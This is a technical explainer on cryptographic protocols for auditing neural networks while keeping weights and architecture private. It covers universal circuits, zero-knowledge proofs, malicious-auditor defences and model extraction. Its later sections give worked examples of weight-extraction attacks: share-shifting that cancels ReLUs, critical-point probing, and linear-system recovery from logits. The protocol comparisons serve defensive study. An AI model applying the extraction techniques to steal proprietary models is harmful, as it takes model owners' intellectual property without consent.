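Private function evaluation turns the circuit, which both parties normally know, into one party's secret input. The usual tool is a universal circuit, which can imitate any other circuit up to a certain size. It works like a processor that reads a program and some data. If *p* is the program that describes a function *f*, and *x* is the data, then

*U*(*p*, *x*) = *f*(*x*)

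Both parties can know *U*, since it is the same for every *f*. The owner enters *p*, the auditor enters *x*, and they run *U* as an ordinary garbled circuit.

A universal circuit has one programmable slot for each gate in the original circuit and a network of switches between the slots. A slot can act as an AND, an OR or any other gate. A switch takes two wires and passes them on unchanged or swaps them. The program *p* is the list of settings for the slots and switches.

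The switches take up most of the space. Any gate may need its input from any earlier gate, and it takes about log₂ *g* bits to name one gate out of *g*. The whole program therefore has on the order of *g* log *g* bits, and a circuit that takes it as input can't be smaller than that. Leslie Valiant found a construction of this order in 1976. Later work has mostly reduced the constant factor, which researchers often measure in AND gates because XOR gates need almost no computation or communication in modern garbled circuits. Valiant's constant was 4.75. *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lowers it to 3, a third below the previous best, and proves that it can't fall below 2.

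With 3*g* log₂ *g* AND gates, the universal circuit for a circuit of a million gates has about 60 AND gates for each original gate. Neural networks need much larger circuits. If each multiplication and the addition that follows it together take 100 gates, one of the convolutions with 37.7 million multiplications has about 3.8 billion gates, and its universal circuit has about 360 billion AND gates. A garbled AND gate commonly takes up 32 bytes, so the owner would have to send about 11.5 terabytes for one layer and one picture.

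Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions*, reduce the overhead by rewiring whole neurons instead of single gates. Each neuron has a standard internal layout that both parties know, but its weights are secret. The switches only have to connect neurons to one another. They tried this on a small sonar target classifier with 60 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. For comparison, they also padded the network to a grid of five layers with 15 neurons each, as an earlier protocol had done.

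| What the owner hides | Gates for neurons (at most) | Gates for rewiring (at most) | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layout, by padding to a 5 × 15 grid | 99,750 | none | 4.2 MB | 11.3 s |
| The wiring | 15,960 | 2,304 | 0.79 MB | 4.0 s |
| The wiring, and the number of neurons up to 75 | 99,750 | 27,371 | 5.4 MB | 13.4 s |

Hiding the wiring made the circuit only 14% larger, while padding made it six times larger. Sadeghi and Schneider calculate that Valiant's construction, applied gate by gate, would have added more than 4 million gates to the 12-neuron version. The auditor still learns the number of neurons (or an upper limit, if the owner pads), the maximum fan-in (the most inputs any neuron takes), the precision of the arithmetic, and the number of inputs and outputs of the network.

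These results don't carry over easily to modern networks. Each neuron in the sonar network compares a weighted sum with a threshold and outputs a single bit, whereas neurons today output numbers with dozens of bits and take many more inputs. In the example language model, some neurons take 4,096 inputs and others 11,008, so a universal circuit that hides which is which has to allow 11,008 inputs for every neuron.

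Mohassel and Sadeghian, in *How to Hide Circuits in MPC*, do without a universal circuit. They separate the problem of hiding which gate feeds which from the problem of hiding what each gate does. All values stay in additive shares, and the owner secretly rearranges the shares between gates. Suppose that two gates have produced 7 and 21, in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The auditor holds the shares 62 and 36, and the owner holds 45 and 85. In the owner's secret circuit, the 21 goes on to two gates and the 7 to one. With homomorphic encryption, the parties can rewire the values like this:

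1. The auditor encrypts 62 and 36 and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner copies and reorders the ciphertexts to get 36, 36 and 62, adds the random masks 31, 80 and 9 inside the encryption, and sends them back.
3. The auditor decrypts 67, 16 and 71, which are its new shares.
4. The owner puts its own shares in the same order, 85, 85 and 45, and subtracts the masks to get 54, 5 and 36.

The new shares add up to 21, 21 and 7. Because every mask is fresh, the auditor can't tell that two of its new shares came from the same gate. To evaluate a gate, the parties run a small protocol in which the owner secretly supplies the gate's type and both receive new shares of the result.

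The number of encryptions in this version grows in proportion to *g*. Another version, which rearranges the shares with switches and oblivious transfers, needs on the order of *g* log *g* operations, but each takes much less computation, so it is faster for most circuit sizes. On test circuits such as the AES cipher, Mohassel and Sadeghian estimate that it takes about half as much work as Valiant's universal circuit. The auditor still learns the number of gates, inputs and outputs, and the security proof covers only semi-honest parties.

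Their method suits neural networks better than universal circuits do because its gates can add or multiply whole numbers. Universal circuits for such arithmetic can grow as fast as *g*⁵. The example convolution needs about 75 million arithmetic gates, or 3.8 billion if each gate handles single bits. But hiding the wiring this way gives up most of what makes hybrid protocols fast. An ordinary hybrid protocol packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and finishes the layer in a few messages, whereas here the parties have to treat each multiplication as a separate gate.

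An owner who mainly worries that the architecture reveals something about the training data has a lower-overhead option. *CryptoSPN* (2020), a protocol for a different kind of model, the sum-product network, can use a randomly generated structure instead of one learned from the data. The client sees the structure but learns nothing about the data from it. Choosing a neural network's architecture by hand gives much the same protection.

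### Splitting the network

An owner can also run part of the network without the auditor, who then doesn't learn even how many layers that part has. In C2PI, which Zhang and colleagues designed for image networks, the parties run only the early layers under cryptography. At an agreed boundary, the auditor adds some noise to its share and sends it to the owner, who combines the two shares and runs the remaining layers alone, in the clear.

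This reduces the auditor's own privacy. The owner sees the model's final answer and the values at the boundary, which still carry information about the picture. After an audit, the owner would have a complete record of how its model answered the secret test.

Zhang and colleagues choose the boundary by experiment. The owner trains a second network to reconstruct pictures from the values at a given layer, starting at the end of the model and working backwards until the reconstructions become recognisable. A reconstruction counts as failed if its structural similarity to the original is below 0.3, where 1 means the pictures are identical. The owner then moves the boundary later if the auditor's noise would reduce accuracy too much. For VGG16, a common image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the boundary was layer 9. Traffic fell from 180 to 72 MB, and accuracy stayed at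 about 92%. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the boundary moved past layer 13, which left little of the network to hide and cut traffic by only 9%.

The boundary is known to be safe only against the attacks that have been tried. Testing with an older attack on the same pictures would have put it between layers 7 and 8, where the new attack still succeeds. A better attack could later work on values that the auditor has already sent. The owner also runs the search for the boundary and gains from placing it early, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that a third party could check it.

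Similarity to the original picture is also the wrong measure for an audit, because an owner who can tell from blurred reconstructions that half the test pictures show weapons has learned a lot about the test.

*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) keeps the cryptographic protection throughout but needs more than one server. A gateway server holds the first layers and runs them with the auditor. Remote servers hold shares of the other weights and finish the computation without the auditor, who learns only the design of the gateway's layers. Compared with Delphi, SECO cuts the client's online time by up to 9.9 times and its online traffic by up to 18.5 times, because the servers take over that work.

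The auditor's inputs stay secret as long as at least one server doesn't pool its data with the others. If the owner ran all the servers, it could pool their data, so an outside organisation would have to run at least one. That organisation, instead of the auditor, would learn the design of the layers it helps to compute. SECO also assumes that every server follows the protocol.

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) divide a language model's weights between a trusted and an untrusted party, so that a company can run most of the model on hardware it doesn't control. Both parties receive the input, so an auditor who needs to keep questions secret can't use this scheme.

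### Proving which model ran

An owner that has hidden its architecture during inference may give it away afterwards, when it proves that it ran the agreed model. In the usual zero-knowledge proof, the architecture is part of the public statement. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) gives this statement for language models as

(*A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*))

where *A* is the architecture, *x* the input, *y* the output and Com(*W*) the commitment to the weights. A scheme from March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), also takes the architecture as public. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), hiding it usually makes the proof more complex and rules out shortcuts that depend on a particular design.

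These proofs raise another problem in an audit, because the owner has to know *x* to produce one. The parties could run the prover under secure computation, but that would be far slower. A spot check is more practical. After the audit, the auditor discloses a random selection of its inputs and the outputs it received, and the owner proves that the committed model gives those outputs. Suppose the owner swapped in another model that picks a different class for 5% of pictures. A check of 64 pictures would catch the swap with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The auditor can't reuse those pictures as secret tests, and the protocol has to compute the model exactly, or an honest owner's outputs may fail the check.

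Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, hide the architecture of convolutional networks in such a proof. They start from rank-one constraints, a standard way to write down a computation. All the numbers in the computation go into one long list *z*, and each constraint has the form

(*a* · *z*)(*b* · *z*) = *c* · *z*

In the check that 3 × 7 = 21, for instance, *a* selects the 3 from the list, *b* the 7 and *c* the 21. The *a*, *b* and *c* of all the constraints together describe the network's structure, and the verifier normally knows them. Guo and colleagues let the owner commit to them instead of revealing them.

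A hidden description gives the owner a new way to cheat. The owner could commit to constraints like 0 × 0 = 0, which hold whatever the output is, and then "prove" any answer. The owner therefore also has to prove that the hidden constraints describe a valid computation. Guo and colleagues adapt the constraint format to make these proofs practical, and report that matrix multiplication can be proved at least three times faster than with the conventional format.

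On VGG16, with 64 inputs proved in one batch, the prover that hides the architecture takes 30% longer than the best earlier prover for convolutional networks, which reveals the architecture. The hiding prover is still 2.3 times faster than zkCNN (2021). The 30% overhead may not hold for an owner who proves one picture at a time.

Other proofs handle larger networks. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) break a network into single matrix operations, prove each one, and compress the results into one proof that conceals how the operations fit together. Their main experiment uses an artificial network with 1,024 identical layers and about 1.07 billion parameters. Generating the proof took 2,091 seconds on 64 virtual processors, about 590 times as long as the computation alone, but the verifier needs only 0.17 seconds to check it. In *Structured Matrix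 Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) present their next system, zkSMART, which proves deep networks faster and also scales to about a billion parameters.

A zero-knowledge proof protects only the messages that the verifier receives. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered architectures from the prover's use of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. Their spy program fills part of the cache, lets the prover run, and measures how long its own data takes to reload. A slow reload means the prover has probably used that part of the cache, and the pattern of slow reloads over time depends on the shapes of the layers. In tests on two proof systems, they identified 98.6% of layer types and 93.2% of settings such as filter sizes. For ResNet-18,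 an 18-layer image network, they recovered the full sequence of layer types and all the connections in 83.3% of trials. The attack doesn't reveal the weights.

An auditor who only exchanges messages with the owner can't use this attack, because the spy program has to run on the owner's machine. The risk is greater for an owner that rents part of a shared server. Such an owner can use a dedicated machine or disguise the layers in software. Deng and colleagues tried a defence that gives groups of similar convolutions a common profile, much like padding. It made proving VGG16 53% slower.

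### Large transformers

None of these systems has hidden the architecture of a large transformer in a published test. The billion-parameter network of Cong and colleagues comes closest in size, but it has no attention layers, and the example language model is more than six times larger. Chen and Khisti mention GPT-4 only as a reason to split models across servers. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for much larger language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents one for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but the proof is meant to hide the parameters rather than the architecture, which DeepSeek has published.

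Padding needs no new cryptography, so an owner could use it with existing protocols for transformers. Adding eight pass-through blocks would take the example language model from 32 blocks to 40 and add about 1.6 billion dummy weights. If running time grows in proportion to the number of blocks, a token that took 832 seconds with BumbleBee would take about three and a half minutes longer. The auditor would learn only that the model has at most 40 blocks.

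The hidden width is harder to disguise. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vector by an average over its whole length, so padding it with dummy entries changes the result unless the owner corrects for them. Padding also widens the tables, which slows down every block. If the auditor receives full logits, it can still work out the true width from them.

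## Guarding against an auditor who breaks the protocol

The protections described so far hold only while the auditor follows the protocol. In most two-party protocols, an auditor who sends altered messages can recover much more of the model than the outputs alone reveal, and the owner cannot detect this. Cryptographers have built protocols for image classifiers that catch such an auditor, but they take seconds to minutes per picture. For language models, an owner still has to rely on a contract, a third server or some other arrangement.

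### How a changed share cancels a ReLU

Anyone who queries a model through an ordinary interface controls only the input. In a hybrid protocol, the auditor also holds one share of every value between layers and must feed that share into the next step. A semi-honest protocol assumes that the auditor feeds in the share it received. If the auditor adds 30 to its share, the secret value goes up by 30. The owner can't detect this, because it receives the auditor's shares only in encrypted form or through oblivious transfer.

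With two such changes, the auditor can cancel a ReLU. Suppose again that arithmetic wraps around at 100 and that the owner's secret weight is 3, but that the auditor's input is now −7. The linear layer produces −21, which appears as 79. In an honest run the ReLU replaces this with 0, so the output reveals only that the weight isn't negative. A dishonest auditor adds 30 before the ReLU and takes it off again afterwards:

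| Step | Auditor's share | Owner's share | Value they add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the linear layer | 36 | 43 | 79, or −21 |
| Auditor adds 30 | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| After ReLU | 39 | 70 | 9 |
| Auditor subtracts 30 | 9 | 70 | 79, or −21 |

The −21 has passed through unchanged. The auditor hasn't seen it, but the following layers now compute with it instead of 0. Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain in their slides that extraction is difficult because of the non-linear layers, and that without them the network would be a linear system. Ordinary algebra can solve such a system, given enough inputs and outputs.

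An auditor who breaks the protocol to shift a neuron's value can also learn things that no number of ordinary queries would reveal. Chen and Fan (2022) point out in *SEEK* that ordinary queries can't determine every weight, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling all the weights that lead into a ReLU neuron and halving all those that lead out of it doesn't change the model's output. An auditor who can shift that neuron's value can tell the two versions apart. The auditor could also identify dummy neurons added as padding, because shifting their values never affects the output.

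### What the published attacks recover

In 2021, Lehmkuhl and colleagues published an attack that recovers a model's exact weights, along with MUSE, a protocol that prevents it. The attack assumes that each query returns logits. It uses 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack then known that used ordinary queries. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on its depth.

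Comparing the attack's query count with another attack's doesn't tell an owner how much a particular audit could leak, but the owner can estimate this roughly. Once the ReLUs no longer affect the output, each logit gives the auditor one equation, so a query that returns *n* logits can determine at most about *n* weights. Chen and Fan therefore put the number of queries per weight at 1/*n*, which is 0.01 for the classifier with 100 classes.

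Chen and Fan's own attack, SEEK, needs only the winning class. A label carries much less information than 100 logits, but it can still show whether a shift inside the network had any effect. On ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, SEEK needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and its average error was below 0.03%. SEEK can attack each layer separately, so it also works on deep networks, and several dishonest auditors could divide the work between them.

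| What each query returns | Attack | Queries per weight | Weights from 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 logits | Lehmkuhl and colleagues | 0.01 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| The winning class | Chen and Fan | 45.8 | About 218 |

A million weights is a large part of many image classifiers. An early convolution with 64 input and output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, so the auditor could recover 27 such layers. A late convolution with 512 input and output channels has 2.36 million weights, and the auditor would recover less than half of them. Recovering all of a 100-class model the size of ResNet-18 would take about 117,000 queries.

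The 218 weights recovered from labels alone amount to about eight 3 × 3 filters in a first layer that takes colour images. Recovering all of ResNet-18 this way would take about 536 million queries. Restricting the output to labels therefore makes share-shifting about 4,600 times less productive for the 100-class model, but doesn't prevent it.

The estimate for logits may be too high for a deep network. Chen and Fan write that no one had tried the logit attack on networks deeper than ten layers, and that numerical errors can build up in very deep networks. However, Lehmkuhl and colleagues report in their slides that they tested networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack had handled.

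Both attacks target image networks with ReLUs, and neither paper tests a transformer. The softmax in a transformer's attention layers isn't piecewise linear like ReLU, so the auditor can't cancel it in the same way. But Chen and Fan expect their method to work on activation functions that are linear over part of their range, such as swish, which Llama-2 uses in its feed-forward layers. A language model may therefore not be safe, particularly because each token could return 32,000 logits instead of 100.

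### Authenticated shares

The standard defense is a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The owner picks a key α, and for every shared value *x* the parties also hold shares of the tag α*x*. If the auditor changes its share of *x*, the tag no longer matches the value.

An example works better with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, such as 101. If it wrapped around at 100, an auditor could shift a value by 50, leave the tag unchanged and escape detection half the time, because 50 times any even key wraps around to 0.

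In this arithmetic, −21 appears as 80. Suppose the auditor's share of this value is 36 and the owner's is 44. If the owner's key is 8, the tag is 8 × 80 = 640, which wraps around to 34. The auditor's share of the tag might be 90 and the owner's 45. Now suppose the auditor adds 30 to its share of the value. The value becomes 110, which wraps around to 9. The correct tag for 9 is 8 × 9 = 72, so the auditor must also add 38 to its share of the tag. That 38 is 8 × 30 after wrapping around, and the auditor doesn't know the key, so whatever it adds has a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

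In general, an auditor who adds β to the value and β′ to the tag escapes detection only if

α*x* + β′ = α(*x* + β), or β′ = αβ

Real protocols use much larger primes. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses a 44-bit prime and provides 40 bits of statistical security, so a cheating auditor has roughly a one in a trillion chance of success.

The tags have to follow the values through the whole network without revealing the key to the auditor. In the SIMC family of protocols, a query runs like this:

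1. The owner draws a secret key α.
2. At the first linear layer, the auditor sends its encrypted input with a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext is valid. The owner computes both *Wx* and α*Wx* inside the encryption, masks them with random numbers and returns them. Both parties now hold shares of the value and of its tag.
3. At a ReLU, the parties obtain shares of the result, of the result's tag, and of α times the number that went into the ReLU. If the auditor changed its share before this step, the last of these won't match the tag from the linear layer.
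4. At the next linear layer, the auditor sends its encrypted shares of the value and the tag. The owner uses them to compute a masked difference that comes to zero if the two match.
5. After the last layer, the owner picks random multipliers, and the parties use them to combine all the differences into one shared number. The auditor sends its share of that number. If the total is zero, the owner releases its share of the model's output. Otherwise it stops, and the auditor gets no output from that query.

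The random multipliers keep the auditor from choosing several errors that cancel each other out.

Running the entire network under homomorphic encryption or in a single garbled circuit, which Chen and Fan mention, avoids the need for tags because the auditor never holds an intermediate share it could change. They also considered shuffling the values in each layer, but found that this only makes their attack harder by a constant factor.

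*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) adds noise to the logits and intermediate values instead. It defends against a different attack, in which a malicious client manipulates the model's output. The noise cut that attack's success rate by about 92% and raised the number of queries it needs more than tenfold. This defence is poorly suited to an audit, because the noise would also affect honest measurements and the owner still wouldn't find out who had cheated.

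### What the protection costs

Papers give very different overheads for MUSE. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that its online phase, which begins when the auditor has an input ready, is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in an equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much traffic. But MUSE does most of its cryptographic work in advance, and their slides show a communication overhead of about 20 times for that preparation. Xu and colleagues report that MUSE needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it extends, and Fang and colleagues also put the figure at about 15. Both figures probably include the preparation. Since the parties need fresh garbled circuits for every query, an audit has to allow for the larger overheads.

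Later protocols have removed much of this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the non-linear layers because they produced almost 99% of MUSE's traffic. A garbled circuit already gives the auditor one random-looking key for each output bit, and SIMC uses these keys to deliver the shares of the tags. Chandran and colleagues report that SIMC was even faster than the best semi-honest system at the time.

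SIMC 2.0 makes the garbled circuit smaller by using it only to find the sign of each number. The parties then multiply the number by 1 or 0 outside the circuit, using Beaver triples that carry their own tags. This reduces the AND gates per ReLU from 249 to 161. SIMC 2.0 also speeds up the linear layers by moving some slow operations from encrypted numbers to plain shares.

Fang and colleagues' CRISP, from February 2026, uses function secret sharing instead of garbled circuits. Each party receives a key in advance and uses it to compute its share of a function's result from a masked input. Computing a ReLU and its tags then takes one round of communication. For the linear layers, CRISP uses CKKS, which can encrypt complex numbers. Neural networks use only the real part, so CRISP puts the tag in the imaginary part and processes both with one multiplication.

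| Protocol | Compared with | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, online phase only | A semi-honest equivalent | 1.7 to 2.2 times as long | 1.4 times as much |
| SIMC | MUSE | Up to 11.4 times faster | 23 to 29 times less |
| SIMC 2.0, six large image networks | SIMC | 2.1 to 4.4 times faster | About 30% less |
| CRISP, two small image networks, online phase | SIMC | 35 to 44% less | 72 to 94% less |

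The absolute figures are more useful for planning an audit. Over a fast internet connection, SIMC 2.0 took 65.6 seconds and 3.04 GB of traffic to classify one small colour picture with ResNet-18. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would take seven and a half days and about 30 TB if the parties ran them one after another. With the 152-layer ResNet-152, each picture took 685 seconds and 46 GB, so the same audit would take 79 days and more than 460 TB. The time and traffic for the 32-layer classifier would probably fall between those for the two networks.

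CRISP needs much less traffic than SIMC, but the largest network Fang and colleagues tested it on had seven layers. For that network, CRISP's online phase took 22.4 seconds and used 136 MB of traffic, compared with 34.5 seconds and 2,244 MB for SIMC. Fang and colleagues don't time CRISP against SIMC 2.0.

An owner should ask three questions about CRISP before using it in an audit. The first is who generates the keys for function secret sharing. The owner can't simply do it alone, because whoever knows the masks inside the keys can unmask the auditor's intermediate values. Fang and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party or a separate maliciously secure protocol, though the separate protocol could add considerable overhead. The second is whether the version they measured was fully protected. CRISP's arithmetic wraps around at a power of two, which causes the same trouble with tags as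 wrapping around at 100. Computing with extra bits fixes this, but the experiments used 32-bit numbers. The third is whether CRISP can safely omit an earlier protocol's check against selective failure attacks, in which a cheater learns something from whether the protocol stops. Fang and colleagues argue that such an attack is unrealistic for neural networks and that their final check would catch the altered shares anyway, but an owner with a valuable model may want an independent cryptographer to confirm this.

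If the parties reuse a garbled circuit, SIMC is open to the leak of layer values that Fang and colleagues found. Each key that delivers a tag carries an extra bit, which indicates which of two ciphertexts the auditor should open. In a fresh circuit the owner assigns these bits at random, so they reveal nothing. When the same circuit is used for many inputs, the same bit always stands for the same value, and the auditor can start to match bits to values. The tags don't prevent this, because the auditor doesn't need to change anything. SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol, which uses a fresh circuit each time. The weakness would arise only if a developer added reuse to save time, so an owner should compare the software it receives with the version in the proof.

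The available software may not be ready for use in an audit. The publisher of the MUSE code, mc2-project, describes it as an academic prototype that has not had careful code review. Several components needed for full security are incomplete.

### Protocols for transformers

There are fewer options for the example language model. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, October 2025) describes maliciously secure two-party inference for transformers as an open challenge. It compares seven two-party systems, including Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee, none of which is secure against malicious parties.

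Newer two-party designs still make the weaker assumption that the client is semi-honest. *SecMoE* (2026), which covers mixtures of experts, and *EncFormer* (2026), a hybrid protocol from April, both prove security against such a client. Owners also need to check how a paper defines "malicious", because the word doesn't always mean breaking the protocol. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a malicious client sends harmful prompts to an encrypted language model but follows the encryption protocol correctly. A defence against harmful prompts does not stop an auditor from changing its shares.

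Mosformer withstands one server that breaks the protocol, but it needs three servers, each holding shares of the inputs and the weights. Cheng and colleagues ran it on BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, and found it 1.2 to 9 times faster online than several semi-honest systems. The online times exclude key generation, which Mosformer does in advance. In an audit, the owner, the auditor and an outside organisation could run one server each. The owner would have to trust the outside organisation not to collude with the auditor, since the guarantee doesn't cover two dishonest servers.

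Another possibility is a protocol in which the parties communicate only at the start and the end, such as the one *ENSI* (2025) presents for language models. The auditor has no intermediate shares to change, so the attacks on ReLUs don't apply. But ENSI's security claim assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and an auditor could try sending malformed ciphertexts.

Model size is another obstacle. According to *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models about the size of BERT, which has at most a few hundred million parameters. BumbleBee has handled a model as large as the example language model, but without protection against a malicious auditor.

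### When a contract is enough

Lehmkuhl and colleagues developed MUSE for online services, where a company faces many clients with different incentives who can easily remain anonymous. An audit usually has one client, whose name the owner knows and who has signed a contract. A semi-honest protocol is therefore easier to justify for an audit than for a public service.

But a contract deters cheating only if the auditor might get caught. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) uses reputation to justify trusting a cloud provider, because customers would leave if they detected any tampering. The model's owner, however, can't detect an auditor who shifts shares in a semi-honest protocol. The auditor's reputation also doesn't help if an employee, or an intruder on its computers, alters the software without the organisation's knowledge.

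The two sides could make cheating detectable without computing a tag for every value. Before the audit, the auditor commits to a separate random seed for each query. Afterwards, a third party whom both sides trust picks a random sample of queries and receives the auditor's seeds and inputs for only those queries. It reruns the auditor's side of the protocol and compares the messages with those the owner received. The seeds, the inputs and the owner's messages fully determine what an honest auditor would have sent, so any change to a share would show up. If the auditor had cheated in 100 of 10,000 queries, a sample of 300 would expose it with a probability of about 95%. This kind of guarantee, which cryptographers call covert security, deters an auditor who fears being caught but doesn't prevent the damage. By the time of the check, the auditor could already have recovered up to 10,000 weights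 of the 100-class classifier, assuming that it received full logits.

A semi-honest protocol with such checks is reasonable if the auditor has a reputation to lose and the queries return only labels. An audit of 10,000 queries could then expose a few hundred weights. For a language model, a semi-honest protocol may be the only workable two-party option. If so, the owner should ask to inspect the auditor's software and should return no more than the audit needs.

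A contract is not enough when many outside researchers can query the model, when the auditor also works for a competitor, or when losing the weights would cause harm that compensation can't repair. In these cases, the owner of an image classifier can insist on authenticated shares and accept an audit that lasts days or weeks. The owner of a language model can instead use three servers, if the model is small enough, or a secure enclave.

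Authenticated shares protect only the owner. MUSE, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP all assume that the server follows the protocol, on the grounds that a reputable company runs it. In an audit, that company is being examined and may have a reason to cheat, so the auditor needs separate protection.

Authentication also does not prevent model extraction. The security definition that Xu and colleagues use still lets a malicious client learn the model's correct output for every input it chooses, and an auditor can use those outputs to work out the weights without changing any shares.

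## What full logits give away

An auditor who follows every rule can use full logits to recover all the weights of a linear classifier with fewer than a thousand queries. The auditor can also work out a language model's hidden width and most of the information in its last layer. Deep image classifiers are much harder to recover, mainly because the known attacks need inputs that no ordinary test contains.

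### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes each class's score from the input as *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*. With *d* features, each class has *d* weights and one constant, or *d* + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one equation for every class, so *d* + 1 queries are enough for all the classes at once. For a classifier with ten classes that takes greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, 785 queries determine all 7,850 weights and constants.

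Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and one class has the weights 3 and −2 and the constant 5. The picture (1, 1) scores 6, (2, 1) scores 9 and (1, 3) scores 2. Raising the first pixel by 1 raised the score by 3, so the first weight is 3. Raising the second pixel by 2 lowered the score by 4, so the second weight is −2. The constant must then be 6 − 3 + 2 = 5.

The auditor can use any 785 pictures, as long as each adds an equation that doesn't follow from the others. If a pixel is black in every test picture, its weight never affects a score and stays unknown, but the auditor's copy will still give the same scores as the original on pictures where that pixel is black.

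Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on Amazon's commercial service. They trained models in their own accounts and attacked them through the query interface. Amazon returned probabilities instead of logits, but an attacker can recover the logit from the probability in a logistic regression with two classes. The probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*)), so ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is again *w* · *x* + *b*. The researchers copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried.

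Copying a model can also expose its training data. Some models, such as kernel logistic regressions, store training examples as part of their parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered significant information about individual examples from these models. The owner of a linear model should assume that an audit with full scores and more queries than features reveals the whole model.

### ReLU networks

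A ReLU network also follows a linear formula, but only while the same neurons are active. The formula changes whenever the input to a ReLU crosses zero. In a large network, two ordinary test pictures almost always activate different sets of neurons, so their logits come from different formulas and the auditor can't combine them into one system of equations.

The published attacks look for the inputs at which the formula changes, which cryptographers call critical points. Take a network with one neuron, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 5 × ReLU(2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1). At the input (1, 1) the value going into the ReLU is exactly zero. The auditor takes a small step δ from this point in both directions and computes

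*f*(*x* + δ) + *f*(*x* − δ) − 2*f*(*x*)

Where the network is linear, this comes to zero. At the critical point it comes to 5 × |2δ₁ − 3δ₂|, which depends on the neuron's weights:

| Step δ | *f*(*x* + δ) | *f*(*x* − δ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rows show that the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. The last row shows that they have opposite signs, because equal signs would have given 2.5. Since the ReLU's input is zero at (1, 1), the constant must be 1 on the same scale. The auditor now has the weights 2 and −3 and the constant 1, up to a common factor. It can choose any size for that factor, because the next layer can compensate for it.

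The auditor still has to find out whether the numbers are 2, −3 and 1 or −2, 3 and −1, because the signs determine which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. In this tiny network, the output is flat on the side where the neuron is inactive, which reveals the signs. In a larger network, other neurons contribute a slope on both sides, so finding the signs is a separate, harder problem. Once the auditor has the whole first layer, it can compute that layer's outputs and start on the second.

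Full logits make these measurements more precise. If a second logit gives the neuron a weight of 4 instead of 5, crossing the boundary changes the slope of one logit by (10, −15) and of the other by (8, −12). Both are multiples of (2, −3). Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write the table of all these changes as

Δ = *c* *r*ᵀ

where *r* holds the direction of the neuron's incoming weights and *c* its effect on each logit. A classifier with 100 classes thus gives up to 100 measurements of the same direction without any additional queries, and combining them reduces the rounding error. The improvement was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, *c* also reveals the ratio of its outgoing weights, here 5 to 4, although Abad and colleagues say that this doesn't directly strengthen an attack on a whole network.

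### How far these attacks have come

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries, in less than an hour. Their method for finding the signs of the weights took exponential time in the number of neurons, which limited it to small networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this limit in 2024 and found the signs in a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed they already knew the weights' absolute values.

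Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* why nobody had been able to supply those values beyond the third layer. In deeper layers, the steps around a critical point often produce too few independent equations. The older method also mistook critical points of later layers for those of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they carried out the first complete extraction that runs in polynomial time. Their networks had eight hidden layers but only eight neurons in each, so a version for small colour pictures has about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer. On 73% of the input space, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.036%.

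Convolutional networks have only recently become a target. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, ran complete attacks on networks with two convolutions followed by one or two fully connected layers. One attack took about 1.46 million queries and less than three minutes of computing. It also recovered the architecture, which earlier attacks on such networks took as known. A 5 × 5 filter on a greyscale picture gives a weight vector with only 25 nonzero entries, and the distance between neighbouring patches of these entries shows how far the filter moves at each step. This took about 214,000 queries, all of which the attack had to make anyway. So even if the owner hides a small network's architecture during inference, an auditor could recover it from the logits.

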